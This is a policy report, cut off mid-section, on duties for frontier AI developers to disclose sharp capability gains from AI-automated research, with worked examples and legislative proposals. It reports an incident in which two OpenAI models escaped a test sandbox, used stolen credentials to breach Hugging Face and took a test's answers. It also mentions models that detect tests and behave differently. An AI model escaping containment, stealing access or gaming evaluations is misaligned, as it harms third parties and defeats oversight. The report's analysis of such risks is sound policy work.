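# Duties to disclose sharp AI capability gains from self-improvement and automated research

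## How AI speeds up AI development, and what a duty to report it would consist of

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue or spending. These developers now use their own models to help build the next ones, which may be speeding up AI progress. It is hard for outsiders to tell by how much, because most of the evidence is in the companies' own code, computing logs and unreleased models. A disclosure duty would require a developer to report a sharp capability gain from this practice to a regulator, an outside reviewer or the public.

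The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. A machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, he wrote, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

### Building a frontier model

A language model starts out as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text and code and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The average error in those predictions is the training loss. A run uses many chips for weeks or months, and the resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant.

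Later training fixes that. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also give it tasks that a program can grade, such as repairing a bug so that the tests pass, and adjust the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. A task together with its grader is called an environment, and a developer needs a huge number of them. Developers also build software around the model that lets it run commands, open files, keep notes and hand work to other copies of itself. A model equipped this way is called an agent, and better software can raise an agent's scores without any change to the weights.

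Researchers keep changing the recipe at every stage. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), these changes come from researchers, who think of ideas and write the code to test them, and computing power, which runs the tests, and neither is much use without the other.

AI now does much of this work. As of May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The essay also describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the debugging flag responsible, which would normally have taken two to three days. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of company researchers, officials and academics, describes models that also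 filter training data and grade answers at massive scale. One participant from a frontier developer had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have made alone.

People still make most of the decisions about what research to pursue. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing.

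### Self-modification, research automation and the full loop

Companies use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Associated Press, 2026) found that some apply it to any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only to a fully autonomous process. In Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called it "a present phenomenon" in the broadest sense. Anthropic's own essay uses the narrow sense and states, "We are not there yet." Both statements can be true, but a law that used the phrase without defining it would cover either every frontier developer today or none of them, so it helps to have a separate term for each sense.

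*Self-modification* means that an AI system changes its own code, tools, training data or weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that does this. It began with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new versions. The chosen agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A control version in which the original, unimproved agent did all the rewriting scored lower, so some of the gain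 came from earlier changes that made the agent better at improving its code.

The underlying language models didn't change, though, and neither did the search procedure, which the researchers had written themselves. (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites a later system, Hyperagents, in which the agent can also edit the procedure for making modifications.) The scores are also dated, since current models score close to the maximum on SWE-bench. Performance more than doubled without any new model training, so a reporting rule that covered only training runs would have missed the gain.

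AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is closer to commercial development. Gemini models propose programs, automated graders score them, and the best ones are used to generate the next round. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a way to speed up an important piece of Gemini's code by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had slightly shortened the training of its own successor. This is a real feedback loop, but the gain per turn is small. It would take 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time.

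*AI research automation* means that AI systems do AI development work that human researchers and engineers used to do. It comes in degrees, and today people still direct it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-based agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

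OpenAI makes a similar distinction. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction". Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own questions (Fortune, 2026).

From here on, *recursive self-improvement* means only the full loop, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. No developer has reached it. For now, the gains that a disclosure duty could cover come from research automation. Because automation increases gradually, someone has to decide how large a gain counts as sharp.

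### Internal deployment

A company can use a model for months before releasing it to customers, or never release it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be deployed externally.

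Researchers already often start working with new models before the public release, according to participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe. Anthropic's charts list Claude Mythos Preview twice, once under internal access and again on release.

Developers have innocent reasons for part of the delay. They have to test and refine a model before selling it, and their own engineers are convenient first users. Some gains also aren't tied to a product. A cheaper training method, or better software around an existing model, can speed up research for a long time before it produces anything a customer could notice.

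In 2025, most of the researchers who spoke to Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* guessed that companies' internal models were one release ahead of their public ones. They reasoned that a company whose valuation depends on seeming to lead would lose too much by hiding its best work. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, quoted in the same article, suggested this could change once internal models do most of the research, because a developer may then gain more by keeping its best model from rivals than by selling it. Competition still encourages release but doesn't guarantee it, and release dates are a poor guide to when a capability gain happened.

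### Two yardsticks

Effective compute, a common measure of total progress, multiplies the computing power used in training by the gains in software efficiency. Suppose a developer trains with three times as much computing power as last year, and its new methods reach the same training loss with half the computing power the old ones needed. Its effective compute has grown sixfold (3 × 2). The measure works well for pretraining but captures little of the gains from later training or from the software around the model, so it would not reflect the improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

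A capability index is based on test results instead. Any one benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. It links older, easier tests to newer, harder ones through models that took both, which puts models from 2024 and 2026 on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, so a model with twice the score is not twice as capable, but the rate at which scores rise can be compared across periods.

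The acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. For example, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though this finding is disputed. Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work, without AI, to match what they do with it. A labour uplift of four need not produce an acceleration factor of four, because the extra experiments still need chips to run on.

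### The parts of a disclosure duty

Anyone drafting such a duty must settle seven things: the reason for it, the measure, the threshold, the trigger, the report's content, its recipient and how it is checked. A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, can illustrate these. For two years, Larkfield's best models have gained 10 points a year on a capability index. In January, its researchers start using a new internal model, which Larkfield plans to release in September. By the end of March, the index has risen 6 points in three months. That is equivalent to 24 points a year, an acceleration factor of 2.4 relative to the earlier rate.

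The other parts of a reporting duty depend on the reason for it. Toner and colleagues worry that automated research leaves people with less understanding and control of the process, and less time to respond to its results. A government that wants time to respond needs to hear about Larkfield within weeks, but if the aim is to learn how automation is going across the industry, comparable figures from every developer matter more than fast reporting.

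The measure is the quantity the rule applies to, here the acceleration factor on an index. The threshold is the value that counts as sharp, and it needs a period as well as a number. An index jumps when new models arrive, so a one-month window would raise false alarms at Larkfield, while a two-year window would hide a real doubling for much too long. Suppose the threshold is a factor of 2 over three months.

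The trigger, which is easily confused with the threshold, is the fact or finding that starts the duty to report. Larkfield crossed the threshold at the end of March. If the duty starts only when the company finds that it has crossed, the date depends on when its staff do the calculation, and a developer that never does the calculation never has to report. People can also disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A drafter could avoid these problems with a trigger that needs no measurement, such as the first day a new model does research work inside the company, but this would produce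 many reports of little importance.

A duty to report has to specify what the report must contain. Developers already write safety policies, which set out the precautions that different capabilities call for, and periodic risk reports, in which they argue how large the risks from their models are. Either document could include the figures on acceleration, though a regulator would probably want the underlying data too. How much a company will disclose depends partly on who receives the report. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with sensitive detail for the government and a general account for the public. Anthropic already does something like this voluntarily. It showed METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and released a public version to everyone else.

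The check is a way for someone other than the developer to establish that the report is true. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of such a check. METR's staff saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so METR could check much that its readers cannot.

### Scheduled reports, event notices and public statements

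Larkfield's staff do the calculation on 10 April. What happens next depends on the form of the duty.

A scheduled report is due at fixed intervals, whatever has happened. If Larkfield reports to a regulator on 30 June and 31 December, the regulator learns of the gain 81 days after the company does. If the company had found the gain on 1 July, the regulator would have learned of it six months later. The report can be thorough, with the index scores, the computing power behind them and some analysis of how much of the gain came from AI.

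An event notice is due within a set time after a trigger. With a 15-day limit, Larkfield has to write to the regulator by 25 April. It will not know much by then, so the notice might give the factor, the period, the model in use and a first guess at the cause, with a fuller account to follow.

A public statement has a different audience and can come at any time. If the law doesn't specify when to publish or what to include, Larkfield may wait for the September release and write in a blog post that AI has made its researchers "dramatically faster", without giving a figure that anyone could test. A law could instead require Larkfield to publish the speedup factor and the method behind it. Outside researchers could then dispute the number, but rivals would also read it, so Larkfield would have a reason to disclose as little as the law allows.

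If the regulator receives no event notice from Larkfield, it cannot tell whether nothing happened or the company kept quiet. A missing scheduled report is obvious because everyone knows the due date. A drafter can address this weakness in event notices by requiring every scheduled report to state whether a trigger has occurred since the last one. A developer that wanted to hide a gain would then have to put a false statement in writing.

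## Arguments for and against requiring disclosure

Larkfield would face that choice only if a law required it to report. People have made several arguments for such a law, and these arguments support rather different duties.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

The simplest argument for requiring disclosure is that a model can harm people outside the company before government testers see it. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else has access, and testers see a model only when its release is near. On this argument, developers should have to tell someone outside the company what their internal models can do.

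Stix and colleagues argue this at length, but people wary of regulation also accept the point about secrecy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposes setting safety standards for frontier models at this stage, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that the automation of AI research would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Clymer, Duan and colleagues wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that the American and British government institutes that test models assessed them only before external deployment and had no mechanism for tracking internal ones.

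An incident in July 2026 supports the claim about harm. Two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There they took the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring testing before release would not have applied to it.

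Still, this mainly supports reporting incidents and testing internal models. Officials might have learned from a report of a sharp capability gain that OpenAI had an unusually capable model, but probably not that its test environment was leaky. Outsiders clearly lack some information, but that doesn't mean they most need to know how fast progress is.

### Time to prepare

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers "rapidly disclose to their home governments" any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. They reason that society can limit the harm from a catastrophic capability only if it has time to act after a developer tells the government and before malicious or careless people obtain the capability. AI-accelerated research could shorten that time, a danger they call adaptation lag. They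 wrote the paper after a two-day workshop of 20 experts, and its authors include researchers at Chinese universities and Western safety organisations.

The paper also says developers should have this practice in place by the time AI agents could quickly (within a year, for example) reach catastrophic capabilities with help from no more than a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power then used for frontier training. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The paper describes the routes to this point as speculative and acknowledges that AI may never reach it.

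Larkfield's acceleration factor of 2.4 would not by itself fall under this recommendation, which concerns dangerous capabilities rather than speed. Applying it would require the further premise that a sharp gain in speed is an early warning of danger. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) offers some support for that premise. Capability research has clear scores that an automated researcher can work to improve. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, mostly lacks them, because properties such as honesty are hard to define and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Automation may therefore speed up capabilities much more than safety. If that is right, a sharp gain is at least a reason to ask whether safety work has kept pace.

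A few weeks of extra warning also does little for a government that lacks the plans or authority to act on it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly, and estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

### Progress between two reports

Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that new models used to come every six to nine months. The interval fell to three or four months after developers learned to train models that reason through a problem before answering. In his most conservative scenario, research automation cuts it to one or two months. At that pace, three to six new models would appear between half-yearly reviews.

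Lermen makes a similar point with the equation dC/dt = kC, where C is the research ability of AI systems and k is a constant. More able systems improve AI faster, so C grows exponentially. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing power already doubles every seven months, and that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight. Effective compute combines these two trends, so its doubling time τ follows from 1/τ = 1/7 + 1/8, which gives about 3.7 months. At that rate, effective compute would triple in the six months between two of Larkfield's scheduled reports.

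If k is constant, however, the doubling time never changes. On a capability index that gains the same number of points with each doubling, progress would look steady, the acceleration factor would stay at 1, and Larkfield would never have to issue an event notice. A notice would be due only if the doubling time shrank. That depends on whether automated researchers can get around slow experiments, finite data, scarce hardware and diminishing returns to new ideas, which Lermen lists as possible bottlenecks. Fast progress in itself is therefore a better argument for frequent scheduled reports than for notices of sharp gains.

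Automated researchers could also produce text too quickly for the people writing the report to read it all. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, would generate about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read roughly 100 million words in that time. Larkfield's staff would depend on automated summaries about a ten-thousandth the length of the original, and its report to the regulator would summarise those summaries.

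### Power that builds up unseen

Stix and colleagues also argue that a private company could accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. They reason that a company that automates the work of AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable workers, can get ahead of its competitors and then use its lead to get further ahead. They propose "targeted transparency", in which developers share information about a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies before deploying it internally. They suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return.

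The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that the lead would last. Competition still pushes developers to release their models, staff take secrets with them when they change jobs, and rivals make the same discoveries. Confidential reporting also lets a government watch a company, but it does nothing for a public worried about the two acting together. People mainly concerned about concentrated power should probably want at least part of the report to be public.

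### Runaway progress or a stall

Researchers disagree about whether self-improvement would build on itself or stall. Yang, interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), thought the loop might stop after one cycle if the AI cannot judge the quality of what it has built. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expected future models to overcome the existing barriers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called the existing evidence on the feedback loop very uncertain. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) estimated that full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years.

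AI developers hold most of the data that would narrow this range. Outsiders want to know how many experiments AI agents run, how much computing power each improvement takes, and whether doubling the automated research effort still nearly doubles the results. Supporters of disclosure argue that developers should have to supply these figures because governments have to plan for one outcome or the other.

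Disclosure would help researchers estimate how much automation speeds up AI progress. This seems to be the strongest argument for a duty, because it doesn't assume that an intelligence explosion is coming. But developers would have to report ordinary progress too. If they reported only sharp gains, researchers would see the cases where automation sped things up but not those where it stalled, and would overestimate the effect.

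### What 25 AI researchers said

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Ten of the 25 were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample is not representative. The interviews also predate most of the automation that companies reported in 2026.

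Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify every other risk. Adaptation lag came up in 17 transcripts and power concentration in only six, even though the paper's abstract lists power concentration among the concerns participants raised most often. People at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

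Ten of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about secrecy expected developers to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. Those who expected secrecy mentioned competitive advantage and the scarce computing power that serving customers would use.

Participants were split on red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. One participant objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a limit would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late.

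Several of the sceptics preferred transparency and proposed mandatory reports on the automation of AI research, more visibility into internal deployment and continued human oversight. The abstract reports that "almost all" participants favoured measures of this kind, but according to the results section, only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. The study is decent evidence that people who dislike red lines often find reporting acceptable, but it doesn't show a consensus among AI researchers in favour of a legal duty.

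A disclosure threshold has the same specification problem as a red line, since Larkfield's factor of 2 could also fail to match the real danger. But the mistake is less serious, because a company that crosses a badly chosen reporting threshold only has to write a report, while one that crosses a badly chosen red line may have to stop harmless work.

### Thin evidence and false alarms

One objection is that nobody yet knows enough to write rules. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought AI might automate research and that this would turn out to be no big deal, in which case any limit set in advance would look silly. Even people who expect an explosion have described the effect so far as small. A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, commented under Ball's essay that the AI systems of the time sped up research and development by less than 50% overall.

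Supporters can reply that a reporting duty is a way to get the missing evidence. Another participant made this case to Field and colleagues, preferring mandatory reporting to hard limits because it would let people make informed decisions as things develop. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and a legislature can easily spend that long on one bill. Thin evidence is a good reason to hold off on bans and detailed safety standards, but it doesn't justify failing to collect figures, provided they take little work to produce.

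A more awkward problem is that false alarms could make regulators complacent. Lermen raises this concern about tools for catching AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, and adds that even a correct alarm doesn't show people how to respond. An official who has read ten notices about jumps in a capability index that all turned out to be false alarms may read the eleventh less carefully.

A drafter can reduce false alarms by requiring a longer measurement period or a second indicator that agrees with the first. Both delay disclosure, though, and the adaptation-lag argument relies on early notice to give people time to adapt. A better compromise may be to keep the first notice short and confidential, with no automatic consequence beyond a follow-up conversation. A false alarm would then do little harm, and the public would not hear about every temporary jump.

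### Voluntary publication

Developers already publish a good deal about automation voluntarily. Anthropic has published figures on code, and OpenAI has reported that its AI agents now do three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If companies already disclose this much, a legal duty might seem to add only paperwork.

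But each company picks its own measure. Anthropic's share of merged code and OpenAI's ratio of working days are not comparable, and neither yields an acceleration factor, because a day of an agent's work may contribute much more or much less than a day of a researcher's. A company can also stop publishing a figure when it becomes embarrassing or too useful to rivals. Ball, who is not enthusiastic about regulation, similarly complains that the leading developers have been relatively open, but largely on terms they set themselves.

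A clumsy disclosure law could lead companies to replace voluntary cooperation with the legal minimum. METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most detailed outside look so far at one developer's speed, was voluntary. Another objection is that disclosure would leak secrets or feed a race, but that risk depends mostly on who receives the reports.

### Ball's objection and his "better way"

For now, Ball opposes safety and security standards for frontier models, although in his February 2026 essay he agrees with nearly everything that supporters of regulation say about the stakes. He acknowledges that no such standards exist and that AI systems engineered by other AI systems face no special testing requirements. But he thinks officials would probably write bad standards that made safety practices worse, and that advanced AI will soon change both what standards can achieve and what people want from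 them. He calls trusting the developers "the best option on the table", as long as the trust isn't blind.

This is a stronger argument against rules on how to train or secure a model than against disclosure. Ball treats the transparency laws in California and New York as progress, and defends them against the criticism that they let companies write their own safety plans. But a rule that defined a sharp gain would need a measure and a threshold, and Ball's doubts about officials apply to both.

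He himself complains that the two laws provide no way to check whether developers follow their plans. He compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its income in a world without auditing, where nobody could rely on the number. A similar problem arose when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Within a day The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken California's law. There was no trusted institution to settle the dispute, so people argued about it online.

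What Ball proposes, under the heading "A Better Way", is a set of private bodies with expert staff that would verify developers' claims about safety and security. They would:

- check whether a developer does what its public documents promise, and report the findings both publicly and privately;
- help to turn good industry practice into technical standards;
- write reports for the government on what automated AI research means for jobs, competition among developers and national security.

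Federal agencies would oversee these bodies, much as the US securities regulator oversees the private board that sets accounting standards. Ball prefers private bodies because governments struggle to hire experts and buy technology. He expects AI to do much of the checking, which should keep it affordable for new companies. For comparison, he puts the average audit fee at under 0.10% of a public company's revenue, based on an AI analysis of regulatory filings and some quick searches. The scheme wouldn't strictly need a law, since an insurer could require verification before covering a developer's liability.

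Early drafts of the California and New York laws required audits. Legislators removed the provisions, and Ball thinks that was probably right, because the drafts didn't specify who would do the audits, what qualifications they would need or how they would stay financially independent. His essay also leaves most of these questions open. He warns that the costs of verification could shut out new companies, that the industry could capture the verifiers, that the verifiers could join it in lobbying against newcomers, and that verification could become a formality.

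Ball has a stake in the idea. The essay discloses unpaid advisory work for one verification organisation and a small equity position in an AI insurance startup. He announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he had joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team that shapes its policy, including on recursive self-improvement. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill that is also built around independent verification organisations. An aide to one of its sponsors said the final version would require developers to do whatever those organisations considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, which would give the organisations powers well beyond checking.

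Ball's proposal is more a condition for disclosure to work than an alternative to it. Without a duty to report, a developer could avoid scrutiny of how fast it is progressing by making no claims for a verifier to check.

### Those who think disclosure is too little

Reporting a capability gain doesn't slow development, since Larkfield could send its notice on time, with accurate figures, and carry on. Many people inside the industry seem to share this worry. On 28 July 2026, a week after news of the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They write that society may need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the world lacks the tools to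 do it together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but do not ask for a pause now.

The open letter had 1,224 signatures the day after publication, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ball. By a rough count using LinkedIn figures, almost 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

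Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, said he would start with stronger domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because voters and officials cannot make decisions without information. But he said transparency alone won't solve an international race. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter was still too soft and asked how oversight was supposed to solve the problem at all.

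The reply to Soares is that a slowdown also needs oversight, because rivals will hold back only if they can tell whether the others are doing the same. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which a successful slowdown among rival firms depends on trust and transparency. Legislators can also pair reports with the means to act on them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

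Two other members of Congress, George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, introduced a bill in response to the letter. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct a federal testing centre to track how well AI systems do AI research. It would also let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human reviews. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides describes Washington as "essentially flying blind". The bill's summary doesn't mention any duty on developers to disclose information unprompted, so officials would have to know when to ask.

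Others want immediate limits. In a September 2026 statement, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called coordinated pacing "likely the only" means of preventing a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). They had already won disclosure laws and evidently did not think them sufficient. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. It also demanded binding independent oversight and opposed any liability shield for developers (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). MeriTalk reported that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

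Representative Ro Khanna of California has proposed the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban recursive self-improvement and any model that, without human involvement, alters its own basic goals or the controls that contain it or shut it down. Developers could go ahead only after the government had put safeguards in place and a new agency had given its approval. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties. The bill's reach would depend on how it defines recursive self-improvement.

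The ban would also rely on much more intrusive disclosure than Larkfield has faced so far. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that Khanna had shared only a summary of the bill by 29 September 2026. There appear to be no later reports that he has introduced it.

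## Ways to measure how much AI speeds up AI research

A law that monitors, slows or bans self-improvement needs a way to measure it. Larkfield had a convenient one, an index that had risen steadily for two years. Real developers publish a mixture of figures about the work that goes into research and the models that come out of it. According to figures available during 2026, AI had multiplied Anthropic's code output by eight, its researchers' productivity by four (by their own estimate) and its rate of progress by two (by METR's disputed assessment). These figures could all be accurate, because they measure different things.

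### Code written by AI

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. At Anthropic, it rose from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. Google reported that AI generates 50% of its new code (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*).

These percentages depend heavily on what a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged into production. Other software, not people, generated some of the remaining 20%. The share also becomes a less useful measure of speedup as it nears 100%. A developer that goes from 80% to 95% may have sped up a great deal or hardly at all.

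The amount of code engineers produce is a measure with no upper limit. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and ignores quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would never have spent that much of an engineer's time on them, so the fixes didn't save four years of work.

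Coding is also only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before (1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/16) ≈ 1.8). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, with human code review as the new bottleneck. Kwa (2026) gets a slightly higher number in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, arguing from standard economic assumptions that the eightfold rise implies coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

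### Research led by AI

The share of research that AI leads would be more informative, but no frontier developer appears to publish it. OpenAI's ratio of agent working days to human working days does not show who chose the work.

The closest measure is a test of research judgement at Anthropic. Staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human's step or the AI's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

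Anthropic had deliberately picked moments where the human choice could be improved. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is useful for comparing Claude models with each other, but the 64% figure doesn't measure the share of research decisions that Claude makes or should make.

Measuring the actual share of research led by AI would require defining what it means to lead research. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying staff when they make important decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams. Staff would record whether AI had generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. This seems a good idea, though researchers might play down the AI's role to protect their reputations, and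 the answers would reveal a lot about company strategy.

### Staff surveys

Developers can also ask their researchers how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that by November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting about twelvefold gains from internal models. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

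People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

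The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up materially. METR also came to doubt the trial method, because many developers no longer wanted to take on tasks without AI, and those who refuse may be the ones AI helps most. So nobody has a good current estimate of how far self-reports are off. They could even be too low, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people who get used to a tool expect more of it and may stop counting an automated task as part of their job.

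Another problem with Anthropic's poll is that "four times as much" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from a nonprofit that studies AI safety, distinguishes four:

- Serial labour acceleration: the company would do equally well without AI if its staff did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times faster.
- Parallel labour acceleration: it would do equally well without AI if it had four times as many similar people.
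- Current work acceleration: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- Share of work: AI does three quarters of the work, by some count such as lines of code.

Serial acceleration is the measure closest to labour uplift as defined earlier. It is also the most valuable kind of speed-up, because ten people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others, so they cannot do ten times as much useful work as one. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview gave a serial acceleration of 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The post argues that a true serial acceleration of four would be alarming, and would cut the author's median estimate of the time until AI can fully automate coding from four years to about 1.3. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thought in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers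 noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

Redwood Research would like an outside party to survey staff who understand these definitions, using the same questions at every developer. That would be cheap, and a disclosure rule that relies on surveys should probably require it.

### From labour uplift to total progress

Even a perfect measurement of labour uplift would not be an acceleration factor. Getting from one to the other takes two steps.

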